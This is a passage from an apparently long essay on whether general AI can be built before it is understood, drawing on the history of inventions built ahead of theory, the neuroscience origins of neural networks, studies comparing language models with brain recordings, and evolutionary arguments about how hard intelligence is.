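Rollers depend on good ground even more than wheels do. Georgia Tech (2024) describes rollers as effective only on flat, firm, level terrain and along a straight path. The experts in Chandler's discussion generally agreed that poor roads made wheels inefficient too.

The Middle East is probably not an example, though it looks like the obvious one. Wheeled transport disappeared there between about 200 and 500 AD and in most areas did not return until after 1800, according to Piore (2015), in *Professor's Freewheeling Investigation of Wheels*. Bulliet (1973), in *Why They Lost The Wheel*, thinks the camel replaced the wheel because it was cheaper. It ate desert plants that were otherwise useless, and a saddle took little wood. A price edict of the Roman emperor Diocletian implies that carrying goods by camel cost about 20% less than by wagon. Bulliet rejects the common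 explanation that the Roman roads decayed, because people build roads for wheels and because dry Middle Eastern ground suits carts better than muddy European tracks do.

So an animal displaced a successful machine for more than a thousand years because it cost less. Likewise, inventing general AI would not determine how widely people use it.

### Other inventions, with and without theory

Other inventions differ from the wheel in how much their builders knew. Most dates below are for the first well-documented success.

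| Invention | First working version | Main theory | What the builders had | Example in nature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheeled vehicle | By about 3500 BC | Friction, 1699; rolling, 1876 | Carpentry, whorls, perhaps rollers | Almost none |
| Newcomen's steam engine | 1712 | Thermodynamics, 1824 to 1851 | Air pressure, earlier steam pumps | None |
| Smallpox vaccine | 1796 | Germ theory, 1860s to 1880s; antibodies, 1890 | Farm lore, deliberate infection with smallpox | Immunity after cowpox |
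| General anaesthesia | 1846 | Still incomplete | Known effects of ether and nitrous oxide | Fainting, at best |
| Fission bomb | 1945 | Explanation of fission, 1939 | The theory and many measurements | A natural reactor, found in 1972 |
| Transistor | 1947 | Quantum theory of solids, 1928 to 1931 | The theory and very pure germanium | None |
| Laser | 1960 | Stimulated emission, 1917 | The theory and a microwave version | None known at the time |
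| Gold from other metals | 1941, in traces | Nuclear physics, from 1911 | For alchemists, furnaces and assays | Events in stars, unknown to alchemists |
| Fusion power station | None | Fusion in stars, 1930s | Good theory, large experiments | The Sun |

Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built an engine to pump water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The cylinder of his 1712 engine was 21 inches across. Air presses on every square inch with nearly 15 pounds of force, so a perfect vacuum would have given a push of about 5,000 pounds, but the partial vacuum gave considerably less.

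Newcomen's engine drew on earlier discoveries. Evangelista Torricelli showed in the 1640s that air has weight, Otto von Guericke used that weight to drive pistons in the following decades, and Denis Papin described a small steam cylinder in 1690. It isn't clear how much of this work reached Newcomen, but his engine runs on air pressure, and it is hard to imagine that someone who thought air weighed nothing could have designed it.

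What he lacked was a theory of heat and work. Sadi Carnot began one in 1824 by asking how much work an engine could get from a given amount of heat. In modern form, with temperatures measured from absolute zero, the largest possible fraction is

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

An ideal engine running between steam at 100°C and cooling water at 30°C would convert about 19% of its heat into work. Newcomen's engines converted less than 1%, but mine owners bought them anyway because coal at a coal mine was nearly free. A machine can therefore be useful long before its builders know how inefficient it is.

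The vaccine also began with an observation. Country people in England said that milkmaids who had caught cowpox, a mild disease, did not get smallpox. The physician Edward Jenner knew nothing of viruses or antibodies, but in May 1796 he tested the idea by putting matter from a milkmaid's cowpox sore into the arm of an eight-year-old boy, James Phipps. In July he put smallpox matter into the boy, as doctors then commonly did to people in the hope of causing a mild case, and the boy stayed well.

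Anaesthesia is the most extreme case. In October 1846 William Morton, a dentist, gave ether to a patient in Boston while a surgeon removed a growth from his neck. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, the less of it a patient needs. Later researchers identified proteins in nerve cells that anaesthetics act on, but they still can't fully explain how this takes away consciousness.

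Both medical cases are weaker precedents for general AI than they look, because neither Jenner nor Morton had to build the system he acted on. Jenner triggered the immune system the boy already had, and Morton interfered with a working brain. The cases are much better precedents for enhancing human minds, so they count against the assumption that enhancement has to wait for brain science.

### When theory came first

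In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split. Each split releases two or three neutrons, which can split more nuclei. If each split leads to two more, 81 doublings will split roughly all the atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235 in about a millionth of a second.

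Nobody could have developed the atomic bomb by trial and error. Below a certain mass, too many neutrons escape and the chain reaction dies out, so a builder with half the necessary uranium would not get a smaller explosion as a sign of progress. Separating enough uranium-235 took enormous factories, and governments would not have paid for them without a calculation showing that a bomb was possible. That calculation could still be badly wrong about the amount needed. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated that about a pound of uranium-235 might be enough, while the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium.

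The laser shows even more plainly why some inventions have to wait. Einstein worked out in 1917 that light can make an excited atom emit more light of the same kind. A material amplifies light only if more of its atoms are in the higher energy state than in the lower one. At ordinary equilibrium, with equal numbers of states at each level, the ratio between them is

$$\frac{N_{\text{high}}}{N_{\text{low}}} = e^{-\Delta E / kT}$$

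where $\Delta E$ is the energy difference, $T$ the temperature and $k$ a constant. For the red light of a ruby at room temperature, the ratio is about $10^{-30}$. Heating the ruby raises it, but never above one. An inventor could heat materials for centuries without making a laser. Theodore Maiman managed it in 1960 by pumping a ruby with a flash lamp, after others had shown on paper what kind of arrangement to look for.

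The transistor is a less clear-cut case. Physicists at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, inferred from a quantum theory of how electrons move in solids that a piece of semiconductor might amplify a signal. Their first designs failed. While investigating why, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain got amplification in December 1947 from two gold contacts on germanium, a device nobody had planned. They had used theory to decide where to search, but they found the device by experiment. AI research may well go like this if someone develops a partial theory of intelligence.

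### When building failed

Alchemists tried for well over a thousand years to make gold from cheaper metals, and never succeeded. They became skilled at distilling and at making acids, and in 1669 one of them, Hennig Brand, isolated phosphorus while looking for gold in urine. But an atom is gold because of the number of protons in its nucleus, which a furnace can't change. Physicists first made gold in 1941, when they produced radioactive traces of it by bombarding mercury with neutrons.

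Inventors of perpetual-motion machines did worse, because the laws of thermodynamics make their goal impossible. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Salute to the Wheel* describes the overbalanced wheel, whose weighted arms fold in on one side and extend on the other, which was supposed to keep it turning forever. General AI at least doesn't have this problem if it only has to match people, since brains show that human abilities are physically possible.

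But a natural example doesn't guarantee success either. The Sun runs on fusion, and physicists have understood roughly how since the 1930s. They had built a hydrogen bomb by 1952, but no one has built a fusion power station. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules out of a fuel pellet by hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, though the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

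Part of the trouble is that the Sun's method depends on its size. A cubic metre of its core produces less than 300 watts of heat, less than the same volume of living human bodies. The Sun is bright because it is huge, and its gravity holds the fuel together. Reactor designers need far more power from each cubic metre and have no such gravity, so a typical magnetic design has to run at over 100 million degrees, several times hotter than the Sun's core. The brain is a more encouraging example, since it is small, works at body temperature and uses about 20 watts. It may have advantages that engineers can't easily reproduce, but they are less obvious than the Sun's mass.

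### The missing failures

A list of inventions that preceded their theories is easy to compile, but it is weak evidence about the odds of succeeding without a theory. Suppose 1,000 groups try to build something without a theory and 20 succeed, while 50 groups try with a theory and 10 succeed. Two-thirds of the successes come without a theory, yet the groups without one succeed 2% of the time and the others 20%. Predicting whether AI builders will succeed requires the success rate among attempts, but a history of inventions gives only the share of successes that lacked a theory.

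For most of history there was also very little theory, so nearly every early invention came without it. Failures leave fewer traces than successes. Alchemists are famous because so many people practised alchemy for so long, but someone who spent two winters on a pump that never worked is probably forgotten. The survey of precedents that Kokotajlo asked for would have to find such people. Counting the nine cases in the table would prove nothing, because they are all famous.

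Whether an attempt counts as a failure also depends on when one judges it. In 1890 the aeroplane would have been a good example of centuries of wasted effort, and fusion power may look different in 2060 than it does now. Many attempts are more accurately described as "not yet successful", and general AI would have been one of them before the recent language models.

### What favours building first

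The successes seem to have had three helpful conditions in common: a clear measure of success, trials that took few resources, and small steps that were each useful. This list is only a reasonable guess, since it comes from looking back at a few cases.

Newcomen could count the buckets of water his engine raised, and Morton could observe whether his patient screamed. But a clear measure isn't enough. The alchemists had one, because an assayer could separate gold from base metal with heat and lead. They also had a tempting but unreliable measure in colour. Copper turns yellow when alloyed with zinc, so an alchemist who judged by eye could have reported steady progress. AI training has both kinds of measure. A program that checks a mathematical proof is like the assay. Raising an answer's score because human raters like it is closer to judging by colour, since people can like a wrong answer.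 The condition of having a clear measure therefore holds for particular skills but mostly fails for general ability, which has no equivalent of the assay.

AI does better on cheap trials, though less well than it first appears. Adjusting a network's weights once costs almost nothing, and researchers can try an idea on a small network before paying for a large one, much as the Wrights tested small wings. But full-sized training runs are expensive, so developers get few attempts, and small tests can't reveal abilities or faults that appear only in large networks. Trials must also do little harm when they fail. Newcomen's boiler worked at close to atmospheric pressure, but later high-pressure boilers killed people when they burst.

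The strongest part of the case for AI is that it can progress in small steps. The bomb and the laser give the builder nothing below a certain threshold, and the alchemists had no partial success to build on. In training, by contrast, even a slightly better prediction counts as progress. Companies can also sell a language model that is far from general AI and use the money to build the next one. Fusion researchers have nothing comparable to sell, because a reactor that produces half the electricity it uses is worthless as a power station.

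The wheel program of Alacoque and colleagues worked much like training. It used calculus to find which small changes in the distribution of wood would help, and made them. It also shows a limit of such methods, because it could only reshape a single solid piece and so reached the wheelset but not wheels that turn separately. The team's simulation suggests that separate wheels put less stress on the axle, and such wheels also make a cart easier to steer, but someone had to think of making the wheel and axle as separate parts.

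AI researchers face the same limit when they choose how to arrange a network and what to reward, because training improves only what that choice allows. Hannun observed in 2021 that they typically didn't know why one arrangement was more accurate than another, so they chose largely by trial and error. If general AI needs a different arrangement, more training of the present one won't produce it, but researchers may not have to wait for a theory to find it. Carpenters found the separately turning wheel thousands of years before there was a theory of friction, whichever estimate of its date is right. Alacoque and colleagues put it about 500 years after the wheelset and Piore about 300, while Anthony thinks that people used both from early on.

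## How much of today's AI came from studying brains?

Someone has to design a neural network before training can improve it, and the people who designed the first ones wanted to describe the brain. Today's language models still use a version of those networks' basic unit, but most of the later additions came from mathematics and engineering. Learning by reward, which developers use to refine language models and train game-playing programs, began with experiments on animals.

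### The artificial neuron and its learning rules

In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a psychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a self-taught logician, published a mathematical model of a nerve cell. Their cell is either on or off, and it switches on when the number of active inputs reaches a threshold, unless an inhibiting input is also active. A cell with two inputs computes "and" if its threshold is two, and "or" if its threshold is one. Networks of such cells can compute any formula built from "and", "or" and "not". Zador and colleagues point out that John von Neumann drew on the very limited brain science of the 1940s when he designed the layout of the modern computer.

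The model was a crude description of biology. Real nerve cells send out pulses at varying rates, and the connection between two cells can be so unreliable that only one signal in ten gets across. Modern artificial units have dropped the model's on-off rule but still add up their inputs.

A network also needs a way to change its weights. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them gets stronger. In symbols,

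$$\Delta w = \eta\, x\, y$$

where $x$ is the activity of the sending cell, $y$ that of the receiving cell and $\eta$ the size of the step. Nothing in this rule registers a mistake. Frank Rosenblatt, also a psychologist, included one in his perceptron of 1958, a network that learned to sort simple images:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(t - y)\,x$$

Here $t$ is the correct output. If the perceptron outputs 1 when it should output 0, the weight of every active input goes down. If the output is correct, the weights stay the same.

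Rosenblatt's rule needs a right answer for each unit it adjusts, and nobody knows the right answer for a unit in the middle of a network. Backpropagation gets round this by calculating how much each inner weight contributed to the final error. Take a chain of two units in which $h = w_1x$ and $y = w_2h$. The chain rule of calculus gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\; w_2\; x$$

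The engineer Henry Kelley used the same reasoning in 1960 to find the best flight paths, and in 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published a general version for computer programs. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method popular for neural networks in 1986. Rumelhart was a psychologist who wanted to explain the mind, but the mathematics didn't come from studying the mind. Francis Crick, who had turned from DNA to neuroscience, objected in 1989 that brains probably can't learn this way. One reason is that, in the formula, correcting $w_1$ requires the error to travel backwards through a connection of strength $w_2$, and nerve fibres normally carry signals in only one direction.

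### What turned networks into language models

Nearly all large language models use an arrangement called the transformer, which a group of mostly Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its main operation, attention, settles which of the earlier words matter for interpreting the current one. Training gives each word a list of numbers that acts as a query, $q$, and another that acts as a key, $k$. The program compares the current word's query with the key of each word $j$ and turns the results into shares that add up to one:

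$$a_j = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the lists. In "The dog ignored the ball because it was tired", suppose that the exponent for "it" is 2 with "dog" and 0 with "ball". Leaving out the other words, "dog" gets a share of 88% and "ball" 12%, and the program mixes in information about the two in those proportions.

Zador and colleagues trace the transformer's attention mechanism to attention in the brain, though they call the inspiration loose. Its immediate source was machine translation. Earlier programs squeezed a whole sentence into one list of numbers before translating it, and in 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the program look back at individual words instead. The transformer also had to suit the available chips. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley,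 Feng and Serre, 2025) describes its circuits as designed for the parallel processing of graphics processors. The most successful design moved away from the brain in two ways. During training it can handle all the words of a passage at once, whereas a listener hears them one after another. Zador and colleagues themselves also complain that large language models ignore recurrence, the loops through which brains feed activity back into their own circuits.

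Next-word prediction dates back to at least 1948, when Claude Shannon of Bell Labs produced imitation English from statistics about which letters and words follow one another. Models now learn mostly from text that people put online or in books for their own reasons. Chip makers developed graphics processors for video games, and in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, a network for recognising objects, on about 1.2 million labelled photographs. It won that year's main contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Later, prediction error fell steadily as models grew, which gave companies a reason to pay for scaling.

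Even a small component of a neural network can have mixed origins. In 1969, the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima used a model of vision whose units output zero whenever their inputs sum to a negative number. Many language models now use a replacement for these units that Noam Shazeer of Google tested in 2020. He attributed its success to divine benevolence and offered no explanation of why it works.

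### Vision and learning by reward

AlexNet was a convolutional network, the design with the best-documented link to neuroscience. Starting in 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to a bar or edge at a particular place in view, while others respond to the same shape anywhere within a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers modeled on these two kinds of cells. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits.

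A convolutional network slides one small detector over the whole picture. On an image of 200 by 200 pixels, a detector of 5 by 5 pixels needs only 25 weights, while a separate detector at each of the 38,416 possible positions would need 960,400. This reduction depends on treating every part of the image alike, which Hubel and Wiesel's cells don't do. In their 1959 paper, the area a cell responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across, and some cells responded to only one eye. So the engineers got much of the benefit from an assumption that contradicted Hubel and Wiesel's data. Text-only language models don't need convolution, and many systems that take images now cut them into patches for a transformer.

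Learning by reward started with behaviour. In the 1890s Edward Thorndike timed cats as they escaped from boxes and found that they gradually repeated whatever had got them out. Richard Bellman supplied much of the mathematics of choosing a sequence of actions in the 1950s, without any cats. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto knew both subjects, and from their work came temporal-difference learning, which corrects an estimate using the next estimate:

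$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big]$$

$V(s)$ is the expected future reward from situation $s$, $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next situation, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose a game program gives a position a 50% chance of winning and, one move later, estimates its chance at 70%. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and no discount, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 52% without waiting for the game to end.

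In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that certain dopamine cells in monkeys behave much like the bracket in this formula, firing more when a reward is better than expected. But Sutton had published the method in 1988. Later, a program that the company DeepMind built to learn Atari games stored its past moves and practised on random samples of them. Its makers called this technique biologically inspired because the brain seems to replay memories, but Long-Ji Lin had introduced it for robots in 1992, two years before the best-known report of such replay in sleeping rats.

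### What should count as a debt?

In *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and his co-authors give neuroscience a large role in AI. They call the human brain the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible, and see neuroscience as a source of algorithms that mathematics and logic might not suggest. They would treat a newly found feature of brains as an excellent candidate for AI if some mental ability depends on it. On this view, AI owes an idea to neuroscience if brain research suggested it, even if engineers changed it a good deal.

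Zador and colleagues count in much the same way, and their list runs from von Neumann's computer to attention. They concede that AI has often drawn on decades-old findings and that the two fields now exchange ideas far less than they used to. To change this, their NeuroAI programme would train researchers in both fields and set machines an "embodied Turing test", in which an observer must be unable to tell an artificial animal's behaviour from the real one's. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. Researchers would work up from worms and flies through fish and rodents to primates. Zador and colleagues expect the step from animal skills to human intelligence to be much smaller than the work of reproducing those skills. AI has so far developed in a different order, since programs now do research mathematics but no machine can yet do a beaver's work. This doesn't refute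 the programme, but it makes it less likely that abstract reasoning has to wait for the programme to succeed.

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that exploit growing computing power beat methods that rely on human knowledge. In chess, deep search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with search and self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat those built on human knowledge, and in computer vision, learning replaced hand-made descriptions of edges and shapes. All four cases are successes, so they don't show how often simple methods given more computing power have failed.

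"The Bitter Lesson" criticises the habit of building our beliefs about how we think into AI, though people often use it to argue against neuroscience. Sutton wants designers to build in only methods that can discover things, namely search and learning. That would allow a learning rule copied from an animal but exclude a hand-written theory of how animals recognise chairs. His own field, reinforcement learning, also took its problem from animal learning. He would presumably accept that such influences are real but still expect computing power to matter more.

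In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024), Samuel Gershman applies a stricter test, asking whether biological data supplied the technical idea. He concludes that the brain inspired AI researchers only loosely and that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. In reward learning, the data apparently didn't supply the idea. Sutton and Barto published one account of animal conditioning in 1981 and another, using temporal differences, in 1990. Both drew on largely the same experiments, but the researchers had clarified the problem in between. Gershman also doubts that anyone can tell which details of the brain to copy without a theory of the computation, which usually comes from outside neuroscience.

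The dates mostly support Gershman on the technical details, but his test probably undervalues the confidence that brains gave people. When Alan Turing asked in 1950 whether machines could think, biological nervous systems were, as Shimon Ullman notes, the only known systems that carried out complex computations, so early researchers turned to them for guidance. A few kept working on neural networks through decades of disappointing results, and the existence of brains gave them good reason to, much as buzzards encouraged Wilbur Wright.

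However much AI borrowed from brain research, the history supports the idea that people can build first and understand later. The borrowed findings date mostly from the 1940s to the 1960s, when nobody was close to a science of the brain, and some worked only after engineers had simplified them so much that they were no longer true of the brain. Anyone who thinks general AI needs neuroscience has to argue that the next borrowed idea will require much deeper knowledge of the brain than the earlier ones did.

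### What experts expected

Before the recent AI boom, experts in one small survey leaned towards expecting human-level AI to draw on biology. In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) asked people at a conference in January 2011 how similar the first human-level machine would be to the brain. Of the 32 who answered, eight expected something extremely close to biology, such as a brain emulation, twelve expected substantial inspiration from biology, and twelve expected a completely artificial system, related to brains as planes are to birds. With so few answers, this result can't be distinguished from an even split among the three options. Current language models fall somewhere between the last two.

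For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups a more detailed question in 2012 and 2013: people from a conference on the philosophy of AI, people from two AGI conferences, members of a Greek AI association and the most-cited AI researchers. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 replied. Respondents could tick any number of approaches that might contribute most to a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The last column of this table is a rough judgement of what happened.

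| Approach | Share who chose it | Role in current language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive science | 47.9% | Indirect, through some of the pioneers |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% | Small |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0% | None that is obvious |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% | The model itself |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% | Essential |
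| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% | Essential |
| Methods then completely unknown | 32.5% | Arguably the transformer |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% | None |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% | Mostly in checking proofs and programs |
| Robotics | 4.1% | Small |

So the combination that worked took fourth, fifth and sixth place. The margins are thin, since only about four more people chose neuroscience than neural networks. More than a third of respondents chose each part of the combination, so it would be unfair to say they missed what was coming. Müller and Bostrom call the list an eclectic mix and say its particular options don't matter much. Under a demanding definition of general AI, the question is still open, and neuroscience could still justify its ranking.

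The groups differed most on brain emulation, which 46% of people from the AGI conferences chose, compared with none of the most-cited researchers. They did not differ significantly on the other answers.

### Do the models resemble brains anyway?

A network designed with little input from neuroscience could still end up working like a brain. To test this, researchers give the same text or pictures to a person in a scanner and to a model. They fit a formula that predicts the brain's activity from the model's internal numbers, and test it on material they didn't use for the fitting. The usual score is the correlation $r$ between predicted and actual activity. The share of the variation that the prediction accounts for is $r^2$, so a prediction with an $r$ of 0.45 accounts for only about 20%.

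Recordings are noisy, so many studies divide a model's score by the best score anyone could expect, such as how well other people's brains predict the same person's. A model that scores 0.2 where other brains score 0.4 then gets 50%. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best language models predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variation in one set of recordings. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), which Schrimpf co-wrote, re-examined that data set. The raw score fell by half when the test used entirely new topics, not just new sentences from familiar ones. Even models with random, untrained weights still scored about half as high as trained ones.

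The evidence conflicts on whether models become more brain-like as they grow. Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, used public brain recordings from three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. They found that a model's early layers match early brain responses and its later layers match later ones. In the Pythia family of models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the timing of the response it matched rose from 0.44 (which could be chance) at 14 million weights to 0.96 at 12 billion, with the gains levelling off among the largest models.

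AlKhamissi and colleagues also used Pythia models, and found that size doesn't reliably predict similarity to the brain's language areas when they took the same number of units from each model. Without this control, a bigger model gives the formula more numbers to fit with. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a similar test in which the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. But the number of units can't fully explain that advantage, since Raugel and colleagues reduced every model to 50 numbers and still saw a rise with size. Raugel's team used signals from the whole head and looked at the order of events, so the two teams may have measured different things.

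In AlKhamissi and colleagues' study, the models' similarity to the brain peaked after about 8 billion of the 300 billion word fragments used in training. Similarity rose as the models' grammar improved, but it didn't keep rising with their knowledge and reasoning, perhaps because the brain handles those largely outside its language areas. Results from 2026 also point to a plateau as models get larger. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) used scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* and found no systematic gain between about 7 and 14 billion weights. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found 3 billion enough. These models are all far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the plateau may not extend to those.

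Studies of vision models disagree in the same way. Linsley and colleagues compared hundreds of models with recordings from monkeys' brain cells. The fit improved with accuracy until models recognised about 70% of the pictures in a standard test, then got worse. At the 70% mark, the best models explained about half the variation in the cells' responses. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) covers more than 600 models and reports that the match with brain cells levels off while the match with behaviour keeps improving. However, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), by Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, found that bigger models in one family fit human brain scans better. The average correlation rose only from 0.096 to 0.107 while the models grew about fiftyfold. A small gain within one family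 is compatible with a decline across the field, where designs and training methods differ.

The preprint *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) gives the harshest assessment. None of its 146 final comparisons passed all the tests. One test shifts the model's numbers in time so that they no longer line up with the words. If the shifted numbers predict brain activity just as well, the original match did not depend on the words. But the tests are very strict. In one of the data sets, even another person's brain failed the comparison, so a language model could hardly have passed.

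Even if the similarities are real, they don't show that AI needed neuroscience, because the engineers had no such recordings to copy from. Raugel and colleagues compare the result to bats and birds, which evolved wings separately because both had to meet the same physical demands of flying through air. People and language models both have to interpret sentences in which earlier words change the meaning of later ones. Raugel and colleagues found the same ordering in transformers and in models of quite different designs, which suggests that it comes more from the task and the training than from any component borrowed from biology. Gershman thinks such convergence is a useful hint that an algorithm is on the right track, but researchers can only observe it after someone has found the algorithm.

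Better evidence comes from changing how closely a model resembles the brain and seeing how its abilities change. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models that researchers deliberately made less brain-like. Their ability to predict words didn't change significantly, but they did worse on other linguistic tasks. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an experiment that instead nudged ten language models along directions they shared with human brain scans. Their accuracy on reasoning tasks rose by up to 13 points, a benefit separate from what training on language alone gave. If other teams can replicate this, brain data can improve a language model that already works. To show that general AI *needs* such data, someone would have to find an ability that models keep failing to learn without it, however large they get.

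## Does the brain show how hard or how far off general AI is?

The human brain is the only known thing that can do all the mental work general AI would have to do, so people look to it for clues about how hard general AI will be to build and when it might arrive. Some point to the brain's complexity. Others estimate how much computing it does and ask when machines will match that.

### What a complicated brain shows

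Kokotajlo thinks a popular kind of argument that general AI is far off is almost worthless. People who make it argue that the brain has some important feature, that nobody knows how to build it, and that evolution took a very long time to produce it. He asks whether our brains would look any different if general AI needed only a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long.

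He thinks they wouldn't. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and make birth even harder, so an animal does better with specialised circuits that provide the same abilities with less tissue. A childhood ten times as long would give predators ten times as many chances, so animals benefit from being born with instincts. Natural selection can easily find finely tuned circuits because it acts on millions of individuals for millions of generations. And an animal with a capable but completely blank brain might have no urge to reproduce. Much of the brain's complexity may therefore determine what animals want and have little to do with how well they think.

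Bayes' rule makes the argument more precise. If $C$ is the fact that brains are complicated, then

$$\frac{P(\text{easy}\mid C)}{P(\text{hard}\mid C)}=\frac{P(\text{easy})}{P(\text{hard})}\times\frac{P(C\mid\text{easy})}{P(C\mid\text{hard})}$$

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that general AI is easy. Suppose also that brains are certain to be complicated if it is hard, and 95% likely to be complicated if it is easy. Learning that brains are complicated should then lower the 50% only to about 49%. The complexity is still slight evidence that general AI is hard, because a very simple brain would have been a strong sign that it is easy, and we didn't find one. But Kokotajlo claims only that the evidence is *almost* worthless, and he has good reasons for expecting complexity either way.

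He still accepts an argument from the brain if it shows that the missing feature is both necessary and hard to supply. But he suspects that in 1895 someone could have argued plausibly that birds' energy efficiency was such a feature, or that their control in the air was. Both arguments would have been wrong, because aeroplanes didn't need a bird's efficiency and people were able to solve the problem of control.

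Part of his optimism comes from the idea that brute force makes design easier. An engine a hundred times stronger makes many more flying machine designs workable, though it won't make a bad one work. His example was a U-shaped craft with a low centre of gravity and a rotor on each tip. He later admitted that a low centre of gravity doesn't steady such a craft. The mistake is small, but it concerns balance, which Wilbur Wright said was the most important part of the problem, and which engine power couldn't solve.

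Biology also offers more direct reasons for optimism. The brain weighs about three pounds and runs on very little power, so human-level intelligence can't require vast amounts of matter or energy. Our ancestors didn't need calculus or programming to survive, and the large differences between people in mathematical talent suggest that natural selection never strongly favored it. Selection is also a wasteful way to improve anything, since much of it just removes harmful mutations.

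Genes cannot specify the brain's wiring in detail. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, while the brain has at least $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. That is more than 16,000 synapses for every bit. Genes must mostly set up a learner, and experience does the rest. The similarity to training a neural network is encouraging, but those few billion bits may contain very good learning rules that took evolution a long time to find. Hannun argues that most of the computation behind human intelligence took place during evolution, which lasted about $10^9$ times as long as the few years a child needs to become intelligent. If he is right, comparing an AI system's training with one childhood leaves out most of that computation.

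### What our own evolution can show

Flight evolved several times and human-level intelligence only once, so intelligence may be much harder to produce. But evolution produced it without foresight, and the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have both argued from this that human engineers can probably produce it too.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out a problem with that inference. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, or on only one in $10^{1000}$ of them. Either way, everyone who wonders about it lives on a planet where it evolved. Because of this observation selection effect, we can't treat Earth as a planet picked at random.

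How much our existence does tell us depends on an unsettled question in philosophy, which they introduce with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random pick from the people who exist. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads and had a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is now

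$$\frac{0.5\times 1}{0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.01}=\frac{100}{101}\approx 99\%.$$

Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for possibilities with more people in them. Before you learn your room number, this makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning the number exactly cancels that advantage, so heads and tails are each 50% likely again.

If we accept self-indication, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. Under self-sampling alone, our existence is no evidence either way, so we have to look for facts that observers were not guaranteed to find.

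One such fact is that some other animals are clever too. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses independently evolved memory and tool use. So did crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. Intelligent observers could have existed without other clever animals, so finding them is evidence that getting from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal isn't absurdly difficult. It doesn't show whether crow intelligence can be extended to human levels, or whether nerve cells themselves evolved only by unusual luck, since all these animals inherited them from the same ancestor.

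Human-level intelligence evolved only once, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that such intelligence is hard to evolve. Our species drove many others extinct and took over the role of dominant tool-user. If the first such species usually prevents a second from evolving, its members will find themselves alone even if intelligence evolves easily.

Dates provide a little more evidence. Suppose that intelligence requires $n$ "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the rare planets that complete all of them within a habitable period $T$, the share that do so by time $t$ is about

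$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n.$$

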